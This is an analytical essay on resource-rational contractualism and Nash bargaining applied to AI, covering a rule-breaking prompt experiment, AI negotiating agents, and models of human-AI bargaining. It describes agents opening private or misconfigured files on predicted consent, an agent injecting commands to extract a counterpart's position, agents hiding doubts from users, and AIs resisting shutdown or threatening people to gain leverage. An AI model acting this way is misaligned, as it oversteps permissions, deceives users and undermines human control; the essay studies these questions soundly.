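*Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026) replies to the commentaries. It credits the critics with clarifying the theory's limits and uses their objections to revise it, discussing possible extensions, challenges and wider applications. The theory was never presented as covering all of morality, and Lloyd's examples of animals and future generations are among the hardest for it to explain.

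### The Nash product as a target for AI

An AI system often has to act when it can't consult everyone affected. Levine and colleagues propose that it should approximate the agreement those people would reach, and they suggest the Nash bargaining solution as the ideal. The AI would try to maximize the product of everyone's gains, measured from what they call a "non-cooperative baseline". It would also take into account the cost of working out the answer. Out of the available methods, it should choose the one with the highest expected value of

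Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*ₙ − *C*

Here Δ*u* is what each person gains from the arrangement the method leads to, and *C* is the burden of using the method, including computing time, the effort of storing a complicated rule, and the trouble of asking people what they want.

Suppose a familiar rule gives Rose and Bill a gain of 4 each, for a product of 16, with nothing subtracted for using the rule. A simulated negotiation would find an arrangement that gives them 5 each, for a product of 25. If we subtract 6 for running the simulation, the result is 19 and the AI should run it. If we subtract 10, the result is 15 and the AI should follow the rule.

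The subtraction causes a problem because the size of the product depends on the units in which we measure utility. Suppose the formula subtracts 10 for the simulation, and we measure Rose's utility in units half the size, so that her numbers double. The rule now scores 32 and the simulation scores 50 − 10 = 40, so the AI should now run the simulation, even though only the units have changed. The choice of units never affects which arrangement the Nash solution selects, but in this formula it affects how much effort the AI should put into finding it. Designers could avoid this by using the logarithm of the product, because new units would then change both scores by the same amount.

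The formula also needs a condition that nobody loses. If Rose and Bill each lose 5, the product of their changes in utility is 25, the same as if each had gained 5. If an arrangement helps two people and makes no difference to a third, the product is zero however much the first two gain. So the designers have to decide whose gains to include before the AI can calculate the product.

Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to make their idea precise, and they hope for benefits that don't depend on it. For example, a town may forbid loud noise after 10 p.m., but if every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, nobody needs the rule that night. A police officer who receives a complaint can't easily find out what the neighbours agreed. An AI that knew about the agreement and understood what the rule was for could recommend an exception.

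### Testing the idea with prompts

Levine and colleagues also tested whether language models can switch between following rules and simulating negotiations. They wrote four sets of instructions, developed them on 130 cases based on the story of Hank and the stranger, and then tested them on 240 cases in which an AI agent has to decide whether to break a rule. They didn't train any models or calculate any Nash products.

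In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule does little harm and is supposed to benefit everyone. In one of them, an AI assistant needs an old work email to keep a project on schedule. The email is in the private archive of Chloe, a team member who can't be reached. If the project succeeds, the team will share $1.2 million in bonuses and Chloe will have a secure job for two years. In the 120 easy cases, breaking the rule does a lot of harm and gives one person a small benefit. For instance, an assistant could open a file of confidential genetic data to save its user 15 minutes on a footnote.

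The researchers gave the cases to DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They counted the tokens, or pieces of text, that each model produced, because users pay and wait in proportion to that number.

| Instructions to the model | Tokens | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | Very few | Nearly perfect | Noticeably lower |
| Find the most obvious rule and follow it | Few | Nearly perfect | Low |
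| Simulate a negotiation between those affected | Most | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Choose between the rule and the simulation | In between | Nearly perfect | Fairly high |

When the models could choose a method, they usually followed the rule in easy cases and simulated a negotiation more often in hard ones. In Chloe's case, DeepSeek R1 refused to open the archive when told to answer yes or no and when told to follow rules, but agreed under the other two sets of instructions. Having a choice of methods helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most. All four models date from the first half of 2025. The researchers revised their paper in March 2026 without adding newer models, so we don't know whether today's much stronger ones would benefit from these instructions.

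### Who wrote the correct answers?

"Accuracy" here means agreement with answers that the researchers wrote themselves. They decided that the correct answer was to break the rule in every hard case and to follow it in every easy one. They made these decisions by asking what would benefit everyone involved. Then they told the models in the simulation condition to work out what negotiators would agree to if they wanted to maximize mutual benefit, and to ignore all prior assumptions about rights and virtue. The high scores show that the models could apply the researchers' standard when instructed to. They don't show that it is a good standard, or that the people in the stories would really have agreed. (Gemini 2.5 Flash also helped to write the stories that it was later tested on.)

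Some of the answers are open to dispute. In another hard case, an assistant needs a data point for a $1 million grant application. The data point is in a file in a restricted folder belonging to Dr Chen, a collaborator who is offline, and the assistant can open the file only because somebody set the folder's permissions incorrectly. The official answer is that it should open the file. But the money would go to another researcher's group, and it is unclear what Chen would gain. If he gains nothing, the Nash product is zero and the case isn't one of mutual benefit.

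The researchers also told the models to assume that their decision wouldn't set a precedent. That is a reasonable assumption about Hank, who will probably never meet another mysterious stranger. But thousands of people may use the same AI assistant, and it will face similar choices again and again. Suppose it opens private files whenever it predicts that the owner would agree. The owner gains 1 when the prediction is right, which is 95 per cent of the time, and loses 30 when it is wrong. On average, owners lose 0.55 each time, so they would rather have a strict rule that the assistant must ask first. This is still a contractarian argument, but the owners are bargaining over a policy for the assistant rather than a single file.

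Levine and colleagues include such policies in their theory, because people can also imagine negotiating over a rule. But their experiment offered the models only two of the nine methods, neither of which would have led a model to consider the effects of its own policy. They acknowledge that future tests should use more methods and more representative cases.

### When one party has a worse outside option

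Stories in which everybody gains also leave out the question of how to share the gains. Suppose Rose and Bill can earn 100 a day by running a market stall together, and they let an AI divide the money. Rose could earn 40 a day elsewhere, while Bill has no other work. If we measure utility in money, an AI that maximizes the Nash product chooses the *x* for Rose that makes (*x* − 40)(100 − *x*) as large as possible. Rose therefore gets 70 and Bill gets 30. Even if they work equally hard and equally well, Bill gets less because he has no other way to earn money.

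If Bill is poor, the result can be even worse for him, because the first few coins he earns may matter far more to him than later ones. Suppose his utility is the square root of the money he gets, so that four times as much money is worth only twice as much. The AI then gives him 20 instead of 30. An AI that compared Rose's and Bill's welfare and weighted them equally would tend to give Bill more if he needed it more. Here his need costs him 10, because it makes him more anxious to reach a deal.

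Rose and Bill might not have reached the same terms without the AI. People in bargaining experiments made less use of a strong position than theory predicts. Rose might have been embarrassed to ask for 70, or Bill might have refused 30 out of pride. An AI that calculated the Nash solution exactly could therefore treat Bill more harshly than Rose would have.

Levine and colleagues noticed part of this problem in their theory of human judgement. They imagine a rich baker and a poor customer who badly needs bread. The baker could do the most good by giving it away, but Levine and colleagues expect the two to agree on a price. In a footnote, they explain that the customer has some bargaining power because the baker still wants his money, and they acknowledge that many of us believe people with little or no such power still have basic rights. An AI that applies the Nash solution can't derive those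 rights for someone with nothing to offer, so its designers would have to add them as a separate limit on what it may do.

### Who sets the baseline?

Bill's share depends on what the AI counts as his position without a deal, and there are several possibilities. Suppose Rose's other income comes from a pitch where Bill used to earn 40 a day until she forced him off it, and that she would have earned nothing if they had never met. We again measure utility in money.

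| What the AI uses as the baseline | Rose starts from | Bill starts from | Rose gets | Bill gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each could earn today without the other | 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| The same, but the state guarantees everyone an income of 20 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Nothing for either of them | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| What each would have had if they had never met | 0 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| The first baseline, but Rose will cost Bill 20 if he refuses | 40 | −20 | 80 | 20 |

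The AI uses the same rule every time, and Bill gets anything from 20 to 70. Whenever his starting point rises by 1 and Rose's stays the same, he gets 0.5 more. The bargaining theory doesn't determine which line to use, and the phrase "non-cooperative baseline" could describe most of them. In practice, the company that builds the AI or the business that deploys it will choose, unless a law requires a particular baseline. If the AI relies on what people tell it about their alternatives, Rose and Bill will each have a reason to exaggerate.

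Levine and colleagues exclude the last line. In their definition, a contract must leave everyone better off than their best outside option and be free from deception, manipulation and coercion. The second requirement goes beyond mutual advantage. If Rose threatens to wreck Bill's stock unless he accepts 20, both are better off if he accepts than if he refuses.

As with Gauthier's proviso, self-interest supports only part of the requirement. Most people might prefer an AI that ignores threats, because threats would then be a waste of effort. But Rose wouldn't if she is better at threatening others than they are at threatening her.

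A ban on coercion doesn't settle the baseline either. Most people would call it coercion if Rose threatened to wreck Bill's stock, but not if she told him to take 30 or find another partner. The case in which she has already taken his pitch and now bargains politely falls between these. To decide whether she is coercing him, the designers first have to decide whether his normal position is the one he has today or the one he would have had without her. That means choosing a baseline, so they can't use the ban on coercion to choose it for them.

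In their commentary *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin, two of the AI proposal's twelve authors, argue for a modified version of the theory based on impartial deliberation. They think it could identify principles for AI and still let AI systems use efficient short cuts. This would make the theory contractualist in the philosophers' sense. Under this version, Rose could hardly justify to Bill her taking 70 by pointing out that she had driven him off his pitch.

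It would also solve the problem of the baseline, or at least replace it with a discussion of which differences between people should count. But an error theorist will ask why anyone should be impartial. Bill has an obvious reason to want an impartial AI, and so do people who don't know whether they will be in Rose's position or his. A company may want one because customers and regulators wouldn't accept anything else. These are good reasons for the people who have them, but Rose already knows that an AI that counts her other income will give her 70, so she has a reason to look for one that does.

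## AI agents that negotiate for people

An AI that divides Rose and Bill's takings has to choose a baseline for both of them, while an agent that works only for Rose just has to get her good terms. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026), and the suppliers may soon have agents too. Most of the agents researchers have tested are language models following written instructions. If some agents haggle better than others, having a good one becomes a new kind of bargaining power.

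### What a weaker agent costs on one car

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba bargain over 50 real products (electronics, vehicles and property). They gave the buyer's agent the list price and its user's budget, and the seller's agent the list price and the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, at five budget levels, for a total of 20,250 negotiations.

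The researchers then treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and compared it with three weaker ones, using 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. When R1 bought from R1, it got an average of 6.1 per cent off the list price. GPT-3.5 got only 3.0 per cent off when it bought from R1, and gave a 17.4 per cent discount when it sold to R1.

A difference of 3 per cent sounds small, but most of a price covers the seller's costs. One product in the dataset is a Toyota Camry with a list price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. Suppose Bill is the dealer and won't sell below cost, and Rose won't pay more than the list price because she can get the same car for that elsewhere. They have $5,399 to divide. If the average discounts applied to this car, the results would be:

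| Rose's agent | Bill's agent | Price | Rose's gain | Bill's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | $25,346 | $1,649 (31%) | $3,750 (69%) |
| Weak | Strong | $26,188 | $807 (15%) | $4,592 (85%) |
| Strong | Weak | $22,311 | $4,684 (87%) | $715 (13%) |

With the weak agent, Rose pays only 3 per cent more but loses half of her gain. Bill loses four-fifths of his if he has the weak agent. Both still do better than they would without a deal.

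In the experiment, the seller's choice of model affected the average discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller's model moved the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

### Outside offers and mistakes

A bad price doesn't always mean a bad negotiator, because the price also depends on the buyer's other offers. Suppose another dealer offers Rose the same car for $24,000. The surplus is now smaller, but each of her agents gets the same share of it as before. Her weak agent would buy the car from Bill for about $23,640, which is $1,700 less than her strong agent paid when she had no other offer.

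This assumes that the agent uses the offer. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators, including in six scenarios where one side had more power. The people adapted to their situation, while the models stuck to the extremes of the range of possible deals, however much power they had. An agent like that could have a good alternative and fail to use it in bargaining.

Agents can also find alternatives. In *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a Business Times columnist describes an agent that found a cheaper plan from the columnist's own internet provider, then offered to phone the provider and ask for its customer retention team. Someone who can run many agents at once can collect more offers. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes whether people have access to an agent at all from how good their agents are and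 how many they have.

Agents also make mistakes. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the smallest Qwen model exceeded its user's budget in 11.8 per cent of its negotiations as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9 per cent of those as a seller. Some agents with generous budgets paid more than the list price, often after telling the seller how much they could spend. Agents also haggled less when they had more money. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points lower at the least favourable budget level than at the most favourable one, so a rich buyer might get a better price by telling her agent that her budget is smaller than it is.

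Newer models still make mistakes. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* reports a test in which nine recent models chose Christmas presents without haggling. When one listing was an obvious fake, Claude Opus never bought it in 360 attempts, while Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company, bought it 60 per cent of the time. But OpenAI's and Google's mid-range models bought the fake more often than their cheapest ones did. This was one author's test for a trade publication, and it included only one kind of trap.

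A deal can still be mutually advantageous if an unskilled agent gets Rose a smaller share of the gains, but not if the agent overspends so much that she is worse off than if she had bought nothing.

### Are more capable models better negotiators?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in December 2025 in which 69 of the company's employees let its Claude models buy and sell real belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents then haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged the goods from one of the all-Opus runs, which produced 186 of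 the 782 deals made across all four.

For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Part of Opus's advantage may come from finding better opportunities, since the agents chose whom to deal with.

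Other results give less support to the idea that the most capable model wins. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. More capable models wasted less of the possible gains. The least capable group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the most capable. But a model's maker predicted its share of the gains better than its capability did. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's best model kept only 27 per cent when it sold to the other companies' best models.

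One reason may be that some models agree too quickly. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), which tested 13 models, Doubao 2.0 Pro closed its sales in about two rounds and got 55 per cent of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.1 took four or five rounds and got at least 75 per cent. *LLM Rationalis?* concluded that better models don't negotiate better. That is hard to reconcile with Project Deal, unless general ability matters mainly when the gap between two models is as large as that between Opus and Haiku.

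An agent's instructions also affect how much it gets. In Rubinstein's model of haggling, the more patient side gets more, and Liang and Xu found the same with their agents. The patience assigned to each side explained 90 per cent of the variation their design produced in how agents divided the gains. A company can tell its agent to be patient even if delay is expensive for the company. But each agent in the experiment had information about how patient the other was supposed to be, whereas in a real negotiation neither side has much reason to believe the other's claim.

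*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only their instructions differed. They negotiated about 120,000 times (more than 180,000 in the published version, according to MIT Sloan). Agents with warm instructions reached more deals but got less from each, while those with dominant instructions got more from each deal. The agent that claimed the most for itself did so by slipping commands into its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position.

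In Project Deal, by contrast, people who asked for aggressive haggling got no significant benefit from it. They had given Claude only brief instructions in an interview, while the contestants had days to test and revise their prompts. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) compared agents with people bargaining in the same market. The agents' results varied at least as much as the people's, and depended on who had written the instructions. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggests that it could be a new source of inequality.

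### Does the losing side notice?

In the car example, Rose's weak agent gets her a price $807 below the list price. She never learns that a better agent would have paid $25,346, so she may be quite pleased.

Project Deal suggests that people fail to notice such losses. Employees rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Anthropic also asked them to rank their results from all four runs without telling them which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

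With only 28 people, a split of 17 to 11 could easily be chance, but it could also reflect a real preference for Opus. The employees were also ranking everything they had bought and sold, and someone may care more about getting the right snowboard than about saving $2.45. So the survey shows that the disadvantage wasn't obvious to the employees, but not that people can't detect a bad price.

A skilled agent can apparently take a large share without making the other side feel cheated. Vaccaro and colleagues had agents rate the impression their counterparts made. The agent that extracted secrets ranked among the worst 4 per cent, but the agent with the best overall results, which was instructed to prepare carefully before each negotiation, ranked in the 93rd percentile for how much it took and the 97th for the impression it left. These ratings came from other agents, though agents' and people's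 ratings were moderately correlated in a separate part of the competition.

Sometimes an agent doubts a deal but doesn't tell its user. In Search Engine Journal's test, models wrote 315 times that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those cases they bought the fake anyway. They could have asked the user about the suspicious deal first, but never did.

### When every trade helps and the gap still grows

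Suppose Rose and Bill could make 100 small trades a year, each producing a total gain of 10. When they had to haggle in person, only 40 were worth the trouble. They split the gains equally and got 200 each. Now their AI agents make all 100 trades, but Rose's agent negotiates better and gets her 7 of the 10 each time. She ends the year with 700 and Bill with 300.

Every trade benefits both of them, and Bill gets 100 more than he used to, but the gap between them has gone from 0 to 400. Bill comes out ahead only because the agents made so many more trades possible. With only 50 trades, he would have got 150, which is less than before. So Bill can gain from every trade and still lose from the switch to agents.

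Rose can also spend her gains on a better agent, and Bill will want one too. Suppose good agents cost 1 per trade and cheap ones are free. Agents of the same quality split the 10 equally, and a good agent gets 7 of it against a cheap one. Rose's gain comes first in each cell.

| | Bill uses a cheap agent | Bill uses a good agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rose uses a cheap agent | 5, 5 | 3, 6 |
| Rose uses a good agent | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

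This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both pay for a good agent and get 4 instead of 5. The Business Times column warns of an arms race like this between shoppers and businesses. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) also treats the design of agents as a game whose equilibria can harm everyone, and it proposes mediators to change the incentives. If Rose and Bill can both afford good agents, both gain from a mediator that keeps them to cheap ones. But if only Rose can afford a good agent, she gets 6 without the mediator and 5 with it, so she has no selfish reason to agree.

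*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that people without the money or skills to use agents could miss out on the gains, and that agents may work less well in some languages. But shoppers already face companies that know far more about prices than they do, so even a mediocre agent may help someone who would otherwise have paid the list price. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents is worse than existing kinds of inequality, and argues that agents could greatly reduce the power of online platforms over their users.

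### What the proposed remedies would change

The simplest remedy is for a program outside the model to reject any price above the user's budget. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models. Such a check would prevent the worst mistakes, but it would not stop Rose's weak agent, which stayed within her budget.

Giving everyone the same model would help more, though it wouldn't make the terms equal. Buyers and sellers got different shares even when both used the same model, and Vaccaro and colleagues found large differences between agents that shared a model. People would also need help writing their agents' instructions.

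Another proposal is to give agents credentials so that they deal only with agents of similar ability. This could work for people buying and selling used bikes. It would be less useful to someone who needs internet access, because the only providers may be large companies with strong agents.

Sharp and colleagues discuss a publicly provided agent and a minimum standard of quality for agents. One argument for these is that justice requires access to agents, which an error theorist can't accept as a fact. But people who expect to have the weaker agent have good reason to vote for a public one. Sharp and colleagues warn that a single government provider could weaken competition and leave users dependent on it. They also doubt that existing law can do much for people with weak agents, since the harm may come from many small disadvantages rather than a single wrong.

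Disclosing what other buyers had paid could at least let Rose tell that her agent was doing badly. Agents could also disclose what each side is willing to accept. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) sets up a bargaining game in which agents know nothing about the other side, know only whether any price would benefit both, or know both the seller's cost and the buyer's value. Knowing only whether any price would benefit both could prevent pointless haggling without revealing how far either side would go. If both limits were known, Rose's agent could propose splitting the $5,399 equally, at a price of about $24,300, but Bill's agent could still refuse. If only Rose's limit were known, Bill's agent could aim just below it, much as sellers did when buyers revealed their budgets.

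Default terms would improve Rose's position even if her agent were weak. Suppose a law let every buyer insist on the average price others had paid, and that average was $25,500. If Rose's weak agent still got 15 per cent of the remaining surplus, she would pay about $24,900, less than the strong agent paid without the law. But Bill would then have a reason to give fewer discounts, because each one would lower the price later buyers could insist on.

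## People as the weaker party in a bargain with AI

The agents in those experiments bargained on behalf of people, who kept whatever the agents won. An AI with goals of its own would itself be a party to the bargain. This matters even if the AI has no feelings, as long as it reliably acts as if it wanted something, such as to find as many prime numbers as possible. Many people hope that capable AIs would stay on good terms with us because both sides would gain from trade. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, for example, thinks that where AI complements human work, people remain indispensable and so keep their bargaining power.

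### The case for giving AIs contracts and property

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask what would happen under current law to a capable AI whose goals differed from its owner's. The AI would be a company's property, and the company would want to replace it with a version that served the company better. The AI would have reason to resist, because it couldn't pursue its goals after being shut down or retrained. They model this as a game in which each side chooses either to leave the other alone or to attack it, which means trying to disable it for good. Each pair of payoffs lists people's payoff first.

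| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave the AI alone | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| People attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening to punish a rebellious AI wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A law against deleting AIs wouldn't reliably help either. People would lose whatever the AIs gained from it, so the AIs would doubt that people would keep it. The two sides couldn't just sign a peace treaty, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

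Courts can enforce small contracts, though. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for some computing time. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them, as corporations can. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

They leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if every trade has some fixed chance of being the last, the expected total is limited. With a 99.9 per cent chance of another trade each time, each side can expect 1,000 trades worth 3,000 in total, so attacking a peaceful partner is still the better choice. For peace to be the better choice with these payoffs, the chance of another trade has to be above 99.94 per cent.

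Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. The rights would put people and AIs in the position of Hobbes's two neighbours, for whom peace is best if each trusts the other enough. If a long future of trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each should trade only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the two sides were similar enough that each could still help or hurt the other, much as Hobbes assumed people could. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI strong enough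 to reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from us and risk nothing by attacking. Their proposal is for weaker AIs, which they expect to be the main kind in the short and medium term.

### Would an AI that needs nothing from people harm them?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) supports Salib and Goldstein's proposal and is more optimistic about what comes later. In replies to comments on the post, he argues that as people lose influence, they become easier to harm, but there is also less reason to harm them. He points out that hunter-gatherers almost never get in the way of anyone's plans today, though they might if they ran the world's major governments.

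A commenter objected that an AI could profit from threats, for example by offering not to release a pandemic if people doubled its wealth. Both sides would prefer that deal to a pandemic, but the AI could demand far more five minutes later. Barnett answered that people would still be better off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would produce so much. He thinks people could at least expect a comfortable retirement, though he acknowledges that he hasn't fully defended this.

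Hunter-gatherers are an unfortunate example, since farmers and governments have taken most of the land they once lived on. Wanting the land was reason enough to take it, whether or not the people who took it saw them as a threat. Barnett considers a similar worry about wild animals, which die when people clear forests. He expects people to do better than animals because they can negotiate and may be able to enhance their own abilities. He also thinks AIs might adopt a rule of sparing the less capable, in case more advanced AIs overtake them. That rule would be a kind of insurance, and it needn't cover anyone the AIs could easily tell apart from themselves, just as some insurance schemes leave out people disabled from birth.

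### A model of the terms

Whether Barnett is right about retirement depends on what people would get from a peaceful agreement. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, compares such an agreement with life before AI. ("Mutualism" is the biologists' word for a relationship that benefits both partners.)

People and the AI divide one unit of resources. Before AI, people had all of it, which gave them a payoff of 0.632 on a scale from 0 to 1. AI makes people's resources *s* times as productive, so their payoff from a share *x* becomes 1 − *e*⁻ˢˣ. If *s* is 10, they need only a tenth of the resources to live as well as before.

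The rest of the model describes the AI and what happens if talks fail:

- Capability, *k*, is how much the AI achieves towards its goal with each unit of resources.
- Independence is the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without people's help. At 0 it can do nothing without them, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all. To get their help, it has to leave them enough to sustain their work and institutions. We can suppose that this takes 5 per cent of the resources.
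- The cost of conflict is the fraction of their old payoff that people lose if there is no agreement.
- Bargaining power covers advantages such as patience and speed that don't affect the disagreement point.
- Care is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to people's payoff. Its own goal gets the remaining weight.

The parties reach a version of the Nash solution in which the side with more bargaining power has more influence on the terms.

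### Peaceful, efficient and worse than before

Suppose an AI that doesn't care about people depends on them completely but has nearly all the bargaining power. Before there was any AI, people had a payoff of 0.632. If talks fail, they lose half of that, so their disagreement payoff is 0.316. The AI offers them the 5 per cent that will keep them working, which gives them 0.393. They accept because refusing would be worse. There is no fight, and people couldn't get a larger share without the AI getting less, but they still end up with less than they had before the AI existed.

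This can happen because bargaining guarantees people only their disagreement payoff, which may be far below the no-interaction baseline. The farmer with the dammed stream was in the same position. Gauthier's Lockean proviso would forbid such terms, but an AI that doesn't care about people has no more reason to accept the proviso than Rose had to take down her fence.

People can lose from a conflict with an AI even if it never attacks them. If talks fail and the AI can outbid people for land, energy and materials, they will lose some of what they had. But if it can get everything it wants without touching what people have, they will keep their old standard of living, though they and the AI will no longer benefit each other. Mohseni therefore accepts Barnett's argument for an AI of this second kind.

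### When trade alone is enough

An AI without care will give up no more for people's help than the help is worth to it. Suppose its capability is 100 and its independence is 0.6. It can produce 60 alone, or 100 with people's help if it keeps all the resources. It therefore gains from any agreement that gives people less than 40 per cent of the resources, and since people need only 10 per cent, many possible deals would benefit both. If its independence is 0.95, it can produce 95 alone and won't give up more than 5 per cent.

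In general, a deal that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other is possible only if

independence < 1 − (the share people need)

where the share is whichever is larger, the amount that restores their old standard of living or the amount that keeps them productive. Capability doesn't appear in this condition. If the AI became ten times as capable but no more independent, it would produce ten times as much both with people and without them, so their help would still be worth the same fraction of its output.

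People and an AI may not choose a deal that benefits both, even when one exists. Mohseni traces a hypothetical path along which an AI gains independence and bargaining power together, and people need a third of the resources. Such a deal remains possible until the AI is about two-thirds independent. But by the time the AI is about one-third independent, its bargaining power has already pushed people below their old standard of living.

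People could also try to make sure the AI would lose something by refusing. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would automatically destroy resources an AI values if it took over. Suppose the AI no longer needs people's help, but people need a tenth of its output and can destroy 5 units of it. If the AI can produce 10 units, it would lose half of them by refusing, so it would rather give people their tenth. If it can produce 100, it would lose only a twentieth, so it would rather take the loss. Even while the threat works, the relationship isn't to mutual advantage, because the AI would do better if there were no people.

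### How much the AI would have to care

Once the AI is fully independent and people can't threaten it, only care gives it a reason to leave them anything. If people need a share *x* to get back to their baseline payoff *b*, the AI has to give up *kx* of its own output so that they can have *b*. It will prefer to do this only if care × *b* is greater than (1 − care) × *kx*. Its care must therefore be greater than

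*kx* / (*kx* + *b*)

This lower bound holds whichever bargaining solution the parties use. An AI with all the bargaining power needs to care somewhat more than the bound, because each extra bit of resources does people less good than the last, and the AI stops giving once it would rather keep the next bit. The table uses a share of 0.1 and a baseline of 0.632.

| Capability | Output the AI gives up | Minimum care under any bargain | Care needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
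|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.941 | 0.965 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

At a capability of 1,000, an AI that gave 99 per cent of the weight to people and 1 per cent to prime numbers would still leave people worse off than before, because people's payoff can never be more than 1, while the AI could use the tenth they need to produce 100. The figures depend on the units. If we measured the AI's output in units ten times as large, the capability of 1,000 would become 100, and the bound on the weight people need to avoid being left worse off would fall to 0.941. Mohseni therefore relies only on the bound's trend towards 1 as capability grows.

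The trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from extra resources must grow without limit relative to their value to people who are back at their baseline. An AI that looks for prime numbers might meet this condition, since there are always more to find. But if the AI's use for extra resources stopped growing once its capability reached 10, the minimum would stay at 0.61 however capable it became. If it had almost no use for the last tenth of the resources, very little care would be enough.

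Mohseni tested thousands of combinations of assumptions. Among those in which the AI was very independent and had a lot of bargaining power, and conflict was very harmful, the median amount of care needed was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grew with capability and 0.51 if it didn't. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't forecasts, but they show how much the argument relies on the goal's value growing with capability, which Mohseni assumes but doesn't prove. More resources help with almost any open-ended goal, but capable AIs won't necessarily have open-ended goals, and whether they do may depend on how people build them.

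An AI may need to care about people somewhat even if the premise is false, because people might want to be able to correct it as well as to live comfortably. An AI with limited goals would still lose something whenever people corrected it. The more effective the corrections, the more it would lose, and the more it would have to care about people to accept being corrected.

An error theorist can't tell an uncaring AI that it is making a moral mistake. But people can influence what the AI wants before the bargaining starts, an option the bargainers in Hobbes and Gauthier don't have. Mohseni adds that it would be hard to check whether they had succeeded, and hard to keep the AI caring as developers copied and modified it.

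### Promises from a party that is getting stronger

Agreeing on terms while AI still depends on people may not protect them, because a more capable successor could break the agreement. Suppose people now get 0.7 from an AI that needs their help, and they can either stop there or allow the development of a far more capable successor. The successor could give them 0.8 and still achieve much more than the present AI, but once it existed, it could get away with giving them 0.4. People have no reason to believe a promise of 0.8, so they stop development and both sides miss out on the gains.

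The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell have used this commitment problem to explain wars. A country in decline may fight now because it can't trust a rising rival to keep to today's terms later. Hobbes's warning about performing first applies here too, and the risk is greater because the other party gets stronger in the meantime.

An AI that cares moderately about people can make the problem worse. In one of Mohseni's examples, if the AI does not care about people, they halt a transition that could have benefited both sides in 65 per cent of the possible later situations. The figure rises to 86 per cent when the AI's level of care is 0.8, and falls to zero only when that level is above about 0.995. A moderately caring AI already gives people good terms, so they have more to lose by continuing the transition.

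A binding commitment would solve the problem, but it would have to hold against a party that might later outthink whoever enforced it. Its terms would also be open to bargaining, and people would get better ones while they could still refuse to let development continue.

### Who would keep any leverage?

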